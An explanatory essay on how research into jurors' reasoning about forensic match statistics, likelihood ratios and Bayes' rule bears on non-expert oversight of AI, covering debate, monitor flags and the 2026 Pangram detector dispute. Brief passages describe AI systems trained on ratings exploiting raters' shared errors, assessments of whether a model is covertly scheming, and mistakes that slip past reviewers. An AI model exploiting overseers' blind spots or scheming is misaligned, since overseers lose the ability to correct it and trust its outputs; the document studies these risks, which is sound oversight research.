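# What research on lay understanding of statistical forensic evidence implies for non-expert oversight of AI

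## Match statistics, Bayes' rule and the non-expert who must judge

Forensic scientists often report findings as statistics. If blood from a crime scene and blood from a suspect share a type, an expert may tell the jury what fraction of the population has that type. The jurors, few of whom have studied probability, must then work out what that figure implies about guilt. Since the 1980s, psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments on how people do this. People who oversee AI systems face a similar task, since they must accept or reject arguments, some of them quantitative, on subjects they don't know well enough to check. The juror experiments may therefore help predict the mistakes people will make when they judge AI.

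### What a match statistic measures

A forensic match is an examiner's finding that a trace from a crime scene and a sample from a known source agree in the features compared. Examiners can compare blood types, hairs, carpet fibres, shoe prints and DNA profiles, among other things. A match does not prove that the trace came from that source. In *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence in court, Kaye (2025) lists four possible explanations when a defendant's DNA matches DNA from a crime scene. The defendant may be the source. The laboratory may have made a mistake, such as mislabelling a sample, so that the profiles do not really agree. The DNA may have come from a close relative with the same profile, or from an unrelated person who happens to share it.

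The random-match probability is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random from the relevant population would match the trace. If 1% of people have the blood type found at the scene, the random-match probability is 1 in 100. The figure does not account for laboratory error or relatives. Treating it as the probability that the suspect is innocent is the prosecutor's fallacy. The defense attorney's fallacy is to dismiss a match as worthless because many other people would match too.

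Analysts can find how common a blood type is with a simple count. A DNA profile is usually too rare for that, so they calculate its frequency from a model, as Kaye explains. They first estimate how common each allele is, using databases of donors, often from blood banks or paternity cases. An allele is a variant of the DNA at a particular site. Suppose one allele makes up 10% of the copies in the population and another makes up 50%. If people choose their partners without regard to these alleles, the expected share of people who carry one of each is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 10%. Analysts then multiply the shares for all the sites together. Ten sites at 10% each give a frequency of 1 in 10 billion, even though fewer than 10 billion people live on Earth.

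The multiplication is valid only if the sites are statistically independent. The frequencies also differ between ethnic groups, so experts commonly report several figures, and they need a further correction for groups whose members mostly marry each other. Readers cannot tell from the final number which of these choices the expert made.

### The likelihood ratio

Many forensic statisticians prefer to express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. For a match, the two hypotheses are usually that the suspect is the source of the trace and that someone else is. A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help to choose between the hypotheses, and a ratio below 1 means it supports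 the rival.

In one situation, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the random-match probability. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) describe it in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, a review of 17 papers on lay understanding: the DNA comes from one person, there is plenty of it, and the profile is unambiguous. A match is then certain if the suspect is the source, so the numerator of the ratio is 1. The denominator is the random-match probability, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

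Most forensic evidence is less clear-cut, because traces from the same source vary. Two recordings of the same voice differ, and so do two prints from the same finger. Suppose a feature would appear in half of the traces that the suspect leaves and in 1 in 100 of the traces that other people leave. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 divided by 0.01, which is 50. Someone who heard only the "1 in 100" would put it at 100. Some authorities have proposed using a cut-off to decide whether two items are similar enough to call a match, then reporting the random-match probability. Morrison and colleagues object that this wastes data and lets a tiny difference in a measurement decide whether the evidence counts as a match at all.

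### Bayes' rule and a worked case

The likelihood ratio does not give the probability that the suspect is the source. For that one also needs to know how probable it was before the evidence came in. Bayes' rule joins the two, and it is simplest when stated in odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

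posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before taking the evidence into account, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

*Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) uses the example of a murder victim who wounds the killer with a knife. The police find some of the killer's blood, which is of a type found in one person in 100. While questioning the neighbours, a detective notices that one man is wearing a bandage and, from a general impression of him, puts the probability of his guilt at 10%. The detective then learns that the man has the same blood type.

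The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 100, so the posterior odds are 100 to 9, a probability of 100/109, or about 92%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 suspects like this one, 100 would be guilty, and all 100 would match. Of the 900 innocent men, 1 in 100 would match, which makes 9. So 100 of the 109 men who match would be guilty.

The answer depends heavily on the detective's prior probability of guilt. If it was 1 in 1,000, the same blood test would raise it to only about 9%. If it was 50%, the test would raise it to 99%. People also get 99% if they subtract the blood type's 1% frequency from 100%, but that shortcut works only when the odds start out even.

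As Thompson and Schumann state, the calculation also assumes that a guilty suspect is certain to match, that an innocent suspect is no more likely to match than anyone else, and that the only question about guilt is who did it. The last assumption means that the killer's state of mind, for example, is not in dispute.

Bayes' rule describes how one person should revise their own beliefs, but in court the juror supplies the prior odds and an expert supplies the likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that Bayesian decision theory does not support this mixture. They reason that the ratio's denominator is an average over all the other people who might have left the trace, weighted by how plausible the decision maker finds each of them.

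In an invented example, an expert who considers only strangers reports a likelihood ratio of one million. A juror thinks that, if the suspect is not the source, there is a 1% chance that his brother is, and that the brother would have a 1 in 100 chance of matching. For that juror the ratio falls to about 9,900. Lund and Iyer accept that experts may still report likelihood ratios, but want them to show how much the value could change under other reasonable assumptions. Morrison and colleagues start from the premise that experts should use likelihood ratios, and cite endorsements from bodies such as the Royal Statistical Society. The dispute also affects how to interpret the experiments with jurors, because a participant who gives evidence less weight than the expert's number implies may have misunderstood the number or may have thought of a possibility that the expert left out.

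### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers can measure how much weight someone gave a piece of evidence by asking for a probability estimate before and after the person sees it. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the effective likelihood ratio. Suppose a participant reads about the man with the bandage and moves from 10% to 40%. The odds have risen from 1:9 to 2:3, so the effective likelihood ratio is 6, compared with the 100 that the evidence warranted.

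Morrison and colleagues sort the research by what each study counted as understanding, and concentrate on three indicators:

- Sensitivity is giving more weight to stronger evidence than to weaker evidence. Eleven of the 17 papers tested it.
- Orthodoxy is updating as Bayes' rule requires, so that the effective likelihood ratio is equal or close to the one the expert presented. Nine papers tested it.
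- Coherence is interpreting the evidence logically, without errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy or the weak-evidence effect, in which people take weak support for a hypothesis as evidence against it. Nine papers tested this too.

A person can do well on one indicator and badly on another. For example, someone who treats a likelihood ratio of 100 as if it were 3, and a ratio of a million as if it were 8, is sensitive but far from orthodox, so the review calls sensitivity a low bar.

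Orthodoxy is more demanding, but it is also hard to measure. In many studies, participants answer in whole percentages from 0 to 100. The largest change they can make without claiming certainty is from 1% to 99%, an effective likelihood ratio of 9,801. No one can register a ratio of a million on that scale. Also, when participants start at even odds, the correct posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so someone who applied Bayes' rule would give the same answer as someone who committed the prosecutor's fallacy.

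The wording of the question can also make sensible participants appear to misunderstand the statistic. In seven of the papers, the statistic concerned the source of the trace, but the researchers asked how likely the suspect was to be guilty. A participant could reasonably believe that a man left a shoe print and still doubt that he committed the burglary. Participants may also appear to misunderstand a number when they discount it because the expert or the method seems unreliable.

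### The mock-juror study

Most of the evidence comes from mock jurors, research participants who play a juror in a simulated case. The first experiment in Thompson and Schumann is an early example. In half-hour sessions of about ten people, 144 undergraduates, who received course credit, each read a five-page packet about the robbery of a liquor store by a man in a ski mask. The police had caught a suspect nearby who fitted the clerk's description of the robber's height, weight and clothing, and had found the mask and the money in a trash can close to him. At this point participants wrote down the probability that the suspect was guilty, with instructions to set aside reasonable doubt and estimate whether he really did it.

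They then read a summary of expert testimony. It said that a hair from inside the mask was indistinguishable under the microscope from the suspect's hair, and that a study had found that 2% of people would have hair that matched in this way. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read the 2% figure in one wording and half read it in another. Everyone then gave a second estimate. From each person's first estimate, the researchers could calculate what the second should have been under Bayes' rule. Someone who began at 25%, for example, should have finished at about 94%.

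One weakness of this procedure is that people may avoid the bottom of a scale. If a participant thinks the chance of guilt is 5% but writes 20%, the correct second answer calculated from that figure will be too high, and the participant will look too cautious. Thompson and Schumann dealt with this in their second experiment, about the man with the bandage, by giving participants the detective's starting estimate of 10% and asking how far the detective should revise it.

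Later researchers have recruited jury-eligible adults, former jurors and criminal-justice professionals as well as students, but the basic method has changed little. In all but two of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, participants read the testimony instead of hearing it. Only two explained what a likelihood ratio means. Every study collected answers from individuals, so none shows what a jury would do after discussing the evidence. Online recruitment has made large samples cheap, at the risk that some participants pay little attention. Some researchers took the prior odds from one group of people and the posterior odds from another, which Morrison and colleagues consider questionable. Elaborate case stories can also affect the answers in unintended ways. Morrison and colleagues recommend simplifying the stories first, and only later testing groups of jury-eligible people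 who deliberate in person.

These limits are serious for anyone who wants to predict verdicts, but they may matter less for the oversight of AI. A person who rates an AI system's output is often alone, reading text on a screen, without cross-examination or fellow jurors. In those respects, the rater's position is more like a mock juror's than a real juror's is. This comparison is inferred from the two settings and does not cover how similar the content of the evidence is.

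### Why AI developers rely on people who cannot check the answer

Courts use lay jurors because the law gives them the decision, whereas AI developers use human judgment because they cannot write down in rules what they want a system to do. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an alternative in which people answer many questions about whether one output is better than another, and a machine-learning model learns to predict their answers. The developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that the model scores highly, so the system learns to do whatever earns good ratings.

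Errors in the ratings therefore affect the system's outputs. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many answers, but when most raters share a mistake, outputs that benefit from it score well and become more common. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained on human answers may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

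Non-expert oversight means judging AI outputs without the knowledge to check them directly, whether to train the system, approve what it does or correct it. The person judging is the overseer. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats this as a problem about present-day models, which it describes as depending critically on human supervision in training. The institute assumes that the model knows more about the task than the people who rate it. In one of its examples, a rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run. An overseer can be an expert in something else, and as models improve, specialists too will have to judge work that they could not have produced. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that aim to keep human judgment useful in such cases, typically by reducing a hard question to easier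 ones.

Debate is one of these methods. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and an overseer reads the exchange and picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In an example from Irving and Askell, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller may have known nothing about expedited passports, but can follow the point once it is made. Proponents of debate hope that the most convincing argument available to a debater will be a true one.

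In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the overseer decides whether to accept it. If overseers reach the correct answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy on the same questions, the opposing argument has helped them. A jury that hears only the prosecution's expert is in a similar position to an overseer in a consultancy.

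Whether debate works depends on the overseer. Irving and Askell suggest that it may amplify an overseer's strengths or weaknesses. An overseer who is willing to revise a biased view when someone points out the bias could reach answers they would not have found alone, but one who welcomes arguments that flatter the bias would reward debaters for supplying them. Irving and Askell guess that debate helps above some threshold of overseer ability and does harm below it, but they do not know which side of it people are on. The overseer also needs something to check. If only the debaters saw a coin toss, their arguments cannot show the overseer how it landed.

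Irving and Askell concluded that only experiments on people could settle such questions, and they asked social scientists to help run them. AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play the debaters, on questions where the researchers knew the answer and the overseer did not. Jury researchers had already been asking several of their questions about statistical evidence. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether training improves people's judgment, whether groups do better than individuals, and whether expressing a problem in frequencies reduces bias. They also asked whether debates on statistical questions "make it too easy to lie with statistics". As grounds for optimism, they cited forecasting research in which brief training in probability improved people's predictions even one to two years later.

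The UK AISI agenda includes much of this list, credited to Irving and Askell. Its questions include whether developers should give more weight to ratings that people are confident in, whether raters should confer before they answer, and whether extra time helps. Others are what a non-expert can learn from the tone or crispness of an answer, and whether people tend to ignore an AI assistant's advice or follow it slavishly. The agenda is one of the research priorities of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, an international fund that awarded over £27 million in its first round to more than 60 projects across alignment research as a whole. On human judgment, the agenda cites work on group decisions, confidence and how people ask questions, but not the experiments on jurors and match statistics.

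## Which AI arguments have the same structure as a match statistic

Some numbers in AI arguments, like random-match probabilities in forensics, measure how often the evidence would turn up if the conclusion were false. The juror experiments are a fairly direct guide to how people will handle these numbers. Other numbers, such as test scores and forecasts, raise different problems.

### An expense account with a suspicious pattern

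Suppose a company has an AI system review 10,000 expense accounts, 5 of which are fraudulent. The system argues that one account is fraudulent because it shows a certain pattern of claims. Every fraudulent account has this pattern, and only 1 honest account in 1,000 has it. The overseer is a manager who cannot audit the account personally and has to decide whether to accept the argument.

All 5 fraudulent accounts show the pattern, and so do about 10 of the 9,995 honest ones. The probability that this account is fraudulent is therefore about 5 in 15, or one third. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds are 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000, and the likelihood ratio is 1,000, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 2. A manager who subtracts 1 in 1,000 from 100% and concludes that the account is 99.9% likely to be fraudulent commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

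Both of the AI's figures are true, but the argument omits the base rate. If 50 of the accounts were fraudulent instead of 5, the same pattern would mean an 83% chance of fraud. The manager may have no good estimate of how many accounts are fraudulent, since the review is meant to find them.

### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Example | What the number measures | Close to a match statistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
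| Flag | "The monitor flagged this email, and it flags only 0.1% of harmless ones" | How often the monitor raises false alarms | Yes |
| Anomaly | "Only 1 account in 1,000 looks like this" | How rare a feature is | Yes |
| Unlikely by chance | "Chance would produce this pattern 1 time in 1,000" | How often chance alone gives such a result | Yes |
| Benchmark score | "The system answers 92% of the test questions correctly" | Average success on a fixed set of questions | No |
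| Forecast | "The project has a 70% chance of finishing by June" | The probability of the conclusion itself | No |
| Effect estimate | "The new procedure cuts errors by 12%" | The size of a change | No |
| No failures | "The system passed all 300 tests" | The record of a sample | No |

A flag resembles an examiner's statement that two items match. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (Ypma, 2024) shows how to turn such statements into likelihood ratios. If examiners can only answer "same source" or "different source", the ratio for "same source" is 1 minus the false-negative rate, divided by the false-positive rate. If other answers are possible, the ratio is how often examiners make a statement when it is true, divided by how often they make it when it is false. In one test, firearms examiners tied a bullet to a gun in 1,076 of 1,429 cases where the gun had fired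 it, and in 20 of 2,891 cases where it had not. Those rates, about 75% and 0.7%, give a likelihood ratio of about 109.

The same calculation applies to AI-text detectors. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors on posts about disasters, found that one flagged 39.0% of the AI-written posts and 37.8% of the human ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so a flag from that detector is almost no evidence that a post is AI-written. A flag can be uninformative even when false positives are rare. The language model Gemma, when used to classify the posts, flagged only 1.6% of the human posts and the same percentage of the AI posts.

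An AI's anomaly finding often states how rare a pattern is among honest accounts but not how common it is among fraudulent ones. If the pattern appeared in 1 in 1,000 accounts in both groups, it would not be evidence of fraud. In forensic work, the trace at the crime scene determines which features the examiner should compare, whereas an AI looking for anomalies can try many patterns. If it checks an honest account for 1,000 independent patterns, each found in 1 in 1,000 honest accounts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one.

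An argument that something would rarely happen by chance usually rests on a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if only chance were involved. Like a random-match probability, a p-value is calculated assuming that the hypothesis of interest is false. But it includes more extreme results as well as the one observed, so dividing 1 by it does not give a likelihood ratio. Chance may also be the wrong alternative to consider. For example, an employee's claims might look odd because the employee works nights.

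Forecasts differ more sharply from match statistics. A 70% forecast is already a probability of the conclusion, so the overseer doesn't have to derive one from the probability of the evidence. The overseer needs to know whether the forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. For a benchmark score, the main difficulty is judging whether the test questions resemble the real work. For an effect estimate, it is judging how uncertain the figure is and what the researchers compared.

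Some of the most important AI arguments do not closely resemble a match statistic. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses assessments that end in a probability that a new AI system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing its own objective. Researchers cannot measure scheming directly, so they test stand-ins such as honesty and judge how much the results imply. They must also work out how far the results depend on the same assumptions and could all be wrong together. A monitor's flag may be one item in such an assessment, but experiments on match statistics provide little evidence about how well people would judge the whole assessment.

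### No failures in 300 tests

How strongly "the system passed all 300 tests" supports a claim of safety depends on how often an unsafe system would pass them all. If the tests are independent, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99^300), and a system with a higher failure rate has a lower chance. The result is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day could pass every test and still fail about 100 times a day. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

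The 95% in this result describes the test procedure, which a system that fails at least 1% of the time would pass at most about 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this system's failure rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how reliable the system seemed beforehand. Forensic research on inverted probabilities could apply to people who confuse the two. Research on how jurors react to an examiner's test record is also relevant, since a fingerprint examiner might likewise report no errors in 300 comparisons.

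Other forensic findings have no clear counterpart in AI oversight. The defense attorney's fallacy requires a population of other people who would match, and the AI argument has no such population. The effective likelihood ratios that researchers have measured for a matching hair or blood type don't apply either, because participants in those studies were judging one suspect, while the overseer is estimating a rate. An experiment about a single hair also cannot show whether people will ask if the 300 tests were independent or resembled real use.

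### The dispute over AI-text detectors

In 2026 people argued publicly about a number with the same structure as a match statistic. Pangram is a commercial program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Its makers aim for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. According to Pangram's website, in May someone ran the program on a story that had won a regional prize in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and it labelled the story 100% AI-generated.

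The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, questioned the winners, examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files, and concluded that AI had not written the winning stories. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, the foundation's director-general, Farook (2026), said detectors are useful indicators but cannot give conclusive evidence on their own. In October, a similar accusation against the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing shifted the debate to racism and what Pangram's error rates mean.

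The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objected to descriptions of Pangram as highly "accurate". Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, so it depends on how many of the test texts came from an AI. Wheeler (2026), who recommends Pangram, makes much the same point and wants to see the false-positive and false-negative rates instead.

Bender also criticised Pangram for publishing some studies with only one of the two rates. For someone facing an accusation, the false-positive rate matters far more. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts and missed 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences. Those figures give a flag a likelihood ratio of about 2,700. Even if Pangram caught every AI-rewritten abstract, the ratio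 would less than double. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate matters more, because the 95% interval runs up to 0.11%, and at that rate the ratio would be about 500.

The sharpest disagreement was over Pangram's report of no false positives on 25,996 student essays. Bender replied that perfect results usually point to a faulty test, such as one that uses texts from the training data. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, answered that developers can choose to make false positives very rare by accepting more misses. The arithmetic supports Hullman. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, one would expect 2.6 false flags among that many essays, and the chance of getting none would be about 7%. Getting none would be lucky, but it would not indicate a faulty test. The score also does not show that the rate is zero, since it is consistent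 with rates up to about 1 in 8,700.

In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint, who runs a community for readers of romance novels, tried to address Bender's worry about training data. The blogger bought 45 old books that seemed to have no digital edition, scanned them and submitted all 8,029 segments to Pangram, which marked four as AI-written or AI-assisted. All four contained text that the AI-based scanning software had invented. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, almost exactly 1 in 10,000. Together, these tests make the company's figure for ordinary prose hard to dismiss.

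Smaller tests are weaker evidence than their perfect scores suggest. The research organisation Epoch AI found no false positives among 495 human passages, which rules out only rates above about 0.6%. Epoch AI points out that the passages came from just 99 authors, so they were not fully independent. If all five passages by each author always got the same result, the limit would be 3%. Hullman cites a check in which Pangram flagged none of 25 earlier Caine Prize winners, which is reassuring but cannot rule out a rate as high as 11%. Larger tests on people writing in a second language also count against the charge of bias. One found no false positives among 15,420 student documents. Hullman knew of no test on writers of colour in which the researchers had established who wrote each text.

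Even a well-supported false-positive rate does not give the probability that a flagged story is human. veryfineprint made that mistake, explaining the rate of 1 in 10,000 as the chance that a person wrote a flagged text. The true chance depends on the base rate. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents. With that detection rate and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the results are:

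| Share of texts that are AI-written | Chance that a person wrote a flagged text |
|---|---|
| Half | About 1 in 9,700 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 2 |

So veryfineprint's reading is nearly right when half the texts are AI-written, but badly wrong when few are. Base rates can be high. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran another detector, GPTZero, on applications to an American master's programme. It flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle, but virtually none before ChatGPT existed. Pangram's developers have themselves used the base-rate argument against a competitor with a false-positive rate of 9.24%. Their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) points out that when most documents are human-written, most of those such a detector flags will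 be too.

The false-positive rate also varies with the kind of text, much as the frequency of a DNA profile varies between populations. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's account of an earlier version, gives a rate of 0.01% for long creative writing in English and 0.49% for poetry, so a flag on a poem is much weaker evidence than a flag on a long piece of creative writing.

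People also choose which texts to check. They may run a story through a detector because it already reads like AI writing, and human stories like that may be the ones detectors get wrong. If all the false positives fell on the 1% of human texts that most resemble AI writing, the false positive rate within that group would be 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. Ypma similarly warns that counting only the hardest 1% of comparisons could make forensic examiners' likelihood ratios 100 times smaller. The blogger anotherpanacea also argues, in *Stylometric Summer?*, that a benchmark rate does not carry over directly to a highly selected accusation.

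The choice of passage can also affect the result. deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes an accuser who singled out about 300 words of a 5,000-word essay. Pangram classified that section as fully AI-written but the whole essay as fully human.

### When a courtroom result carries over

A finding about mock jurors is a good prediction about AI overseers when both groups are similar people doing the same task, the numbers they judge have the same logical form, and whoever supplies those numbers has comparable incentives. If any of these conditions fails, the finding is better treated as a hypothesis to test on overseers.

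People can make the same mistake with an AI argument as with a match statistic only if the two have the same logical form. For example, a person can confuse a monitor's false-positive rate with the chance that a flagged email is harmless. This mistake isn't possible with a benchmark score, because it doesn't involve a similar pair of probabilities.

People who oversee AI may differ from mock jurors in what they know and how much practice they get. A mock juror usually sees one statistic and never learns whether the suspect was guilty. The manager with the expense accounts may investigate all 15 flagged accounts, find that about 10 are honest, and trust the next year's flags less. Results from students who read a single case may not hold for someone with that experience.

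How much a mistake matters depends on the decision. A manager who believes there is a 99.9% chance that an employee committed fraud, when the chance is one third, will still be right to order an audit, but dismissing the employee would probably be unjust. In many jury experiments, participants estimate a probability, whereas someone overseeing an AI may only have to choose between two answers or decide what to check next.

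Incentives affect which numbers an overseer sees. In *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, Requarth argues that courts can tolerate fingerprint errors of about 1 in 1,000 because they have rules of evidence, cross-examination and appeals, while a detector score on social media has none of these. Requarth concedes that juries almost never hear an error rate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when an AI system is trained to win approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

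## Reading the rarity of a match as the probability of innocence

The prosecutor's fallacy confuses two similar-sounding probabilities, the chance that an innocent person would match and the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Thompson and Schumann, who named the error, heard it from an experienced prosecutor. He reasoned that if 10% of people have a certain blood type, an innocent defendant has a 10% chance of having it, so a defendant who has it is 90% likely to be guilty.

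### Lawyers with briefcases

Thompson and Schumann illustrate the mistake by asking how likely it is that a man who owns a briefcase is a lawyer. Suppose that every lawyer owns a briefcase and that one person in ten in the general population does. The prosecutor's method gives a 90% chance that the man is a lawyer. That is far too high, because lawyers are a small minority. In a town of 10,000 people with 50 lawyers, all 50 would own briefcases, and so would about 995 of the other 9,950 people. Fewer than 5% of the briefcase owners would be lawyers.

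If half the town were lawyers, the chance would be 91%, so the prosecutor's 90% would be nearly right. The fallacy overstates the probability of guilt when the starting probability is below 50%. Someone who thinks a suspect is 20% likely to be guilty, and then learns that he has the culprit's blood type, which 10% of the population shares, should move to 71%, not 90%. When the starting probability is higher, the fallacy helps the defendant, because someone who begins at 80% should move to 98%.

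Thompson and Schumann suggest that the error matters little in practice when the matching trait is rarer than 1 in 100, because the mistaken and correct methods then both give answers close to 100%. This is true only if the suspect was already fairly likely to be guilty. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Taylor, 2018) gives a medical counterexample. In 1989 the writer Leonard Mlodinow tested positive for HIV, and his doctor gave him an alarming prognosis. The test came back positive for 1 in 1,000 uninfected people, and the doctor took this as the chance that Mlodinow was uninfected. But only about 1 in 10,000 people in his low-risk group had the virus. For each infected person who tested positive, about ten uninfected people would too, so his chance of infection was about 1 in 11.

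People can also mistake a test's detection rate for the probability that a positive result is correct. Thompson and Schumann cite research by Eddy (1982), who told physicians that a test had a 90% chance of coming back positive if the patient had a tumour. Most concluded that a patient who tested positive had a 90% chance of having a tumour.

With a likelihood ratio, the fallacy is to treat the ratio as the posterior odds. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) points out that this amounts to assuming even prior odds. In an example adapted from a real case, police find a zip pull in a suspect's garden that is consistent with one missing from a murder victim's jacket. The likelihood ratio is about 100, but there are five million similar zip pulls in the state. If each was equally likely to be the missing one, the prior odds that this one came from the jacket are only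 about 1 to 5 million. The prior odds would be higher if the police had good reason to search the garden, but the posterior odds would be 100 to 1 only if the prior odds were even.

### Dismissing a match because others share it

The defense attorney's fallacy usually begins with an estimate of how many people would match. If 1% of people have a blood type, then about 10,000 people in a city of 1 million have it. Someone who commits the fallacy concludes that the match is nearly worthless as evidence, because the suspect is only one of those 10,000.

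The head count is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. If there was no other evidence against the suspect, he was one of a million possible culprits before the blood test and one of 10,000 afterwards, so the match made him about 100 times more likely to be the culprit. Usually there is other evidence against him, and as Thompson and Schumann explain, most of the other people with the blood type are not suspects.

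Counting the people who would match can be a useful check on the prosecutor's fallacy. Watkins's *Conviction by mathematical error?* discusses a case in which the probability of a chance DNA match was 1 in 20 million. Watkins points out that about three people in the United Kingdom would match, the defendant and two strangers, and that any of them could be the culprit. With no other evidence, the defendant's chance of being the culprit would be one in three. But the DNA would have ruled out almost everyone else in the country, and modest further evidence against the defendant could settle the matter.

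Courts have made the defense attorney's error too. *Are Juries Competent to Evaluate Statistical Evidence?* (Thompson, 1989) describes *People v. Robinson*, a 1970 case in which the defendant and the perpetrator both had type A blood. New York's highest court held that the match had "no probative value" because 40% of the population shared the type. The match has a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which is weak evidence but would still raise a prior probability of 50% to 71%. The court disavowed the ruling in 1985, accepting that such a match can matter a good deal when combined with other evidence.

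### The hair in the ski mask

In the first of two experiments, Thompson and Schumann tested whether the wording of a statistic steers people towards one fallacy or the other. All 144 students learned that the hair of a suspect in a liquor-store robbery matched a hair from the robber's mask, and that 2% of people would match. The expert gave half of them this figure as a conditional probability, a 2% chance that the suspect's hair would be indistinguishable from the robber's "if he were innocent". The expert told the other half that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of 1 million.

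The researchers inferred each student's reasoning from the final estimate of guilt. They counted an answer of exactly 98% as the prosecutor's fallacy, because subtracting 2% from 100% gives 98%. If a student's estimate was the same before and after the hair evidence, they counted it as the defense attorney's fallacy.

| Final estimate | Conditional probability (72 students) | Percentage and head count (72 students) |
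|---|---|---|
| Exactly 98% (prosecutor's fallacy) | 16 (22%) | 3 (4%) |
| Unchanged (defense attorney's fallacy) | 6 (8%) | 12 (17%) |
| Any other answer | 50 (69%) | 57 (79%) |

The difference in how often students committed the prosecutor's fallacy was statistically significant. The opposite shift in the defense attorney's fallacy was only marginally significant, and a larger sample might not have confirmed it. Across all students, the average final estimate of guilt was 72% with the conditional probability and 53% with the percentage and head count, although both groups had received the same information about the hair.

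Afterwards the researchers asked the students to explain their answers. Some who had answered 98% thought it followed directly from the 2% figure. Others argued that if only 2% of people would match, there was only a 2% chance that someone other than the suspect had committed the robbery.

Counting exact answers is a crude way to infer how students reasoned. A student who began at 50% could correctly arrive at 98%, and one who distrusted hair comparison might reasonably leave an estimate unchanged. The count also misses anyone who started from 98% and then lowered the figure to be cautious. Even a fallacious 98% was often not far wrong here, since the correct answers under Bayes' rule averaged 93%, but the same reasoning would produce a much larger error with a suspect picked from a large database. The second version both removed the phrase about innocence and added the head count, so the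 experiment can't show which change mattered.

Goodman (1986), in *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence*, found no support for the prosecutor's fallacy in two studies, one with 233 students and one with 223 jurors. This conflicts less with Thompson and Schumann's result than it seems to, because Goodman tested whether people confused the statistic with the burden of proof, the level of certainty the law requires for a verdict.

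### Making the mistake and failing to spot it

Later studies seem to disagree sharply about how common the prosecutor's fallacy is. Morrison and colleagues report rates of 2% to 17% when participants give their own estimates, somewhat below the 22% in Thompson and Schumann's conditional-probability group. Nance and Morris (2002) gave former jurors and members of jury pools a case in which 1 person in 25 would match, and treated an answer of 96% as a sign of the fallacy. That answer came from 2% of participants who saw the random-match probability and 8% of those who saw the equivalent likelihood ratio. They had worded the random-match version to discourage the fallacy, so 2% is probably lower than usual. The highest rates, 13% and 17%, come from Thompson and colleagues (2025), who showed testimony on video.

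The rates are often much higher when researchers write out a fallacious sentence and ask whether it is correct. Taroni and Aitken (1998) found the largest difference between groups. They showed participants twelve excerpts from real case transcripts, three of which contained the prosecutor's fallacy. According to Morrison and colleagues, students of forensic medicine accepted the fallacious excerpts 69% of the time, students of forensic science 32% and criminal-justice professionals 15%.

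Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave both tasks to the same 541 American adults, recruited online. The participants read about a sexual assault case in which the suspect did not fit the victim's first description of the attacker and had a seemingly credible alibi, but either his DNA or his shoe matched a trace from the victim's bathroom. They first gave a verdict and estimated how likely he was to be guilty. Then they marked six statements as correct or incorrect interpretations of the expert's testimony, or answered "I don't know".

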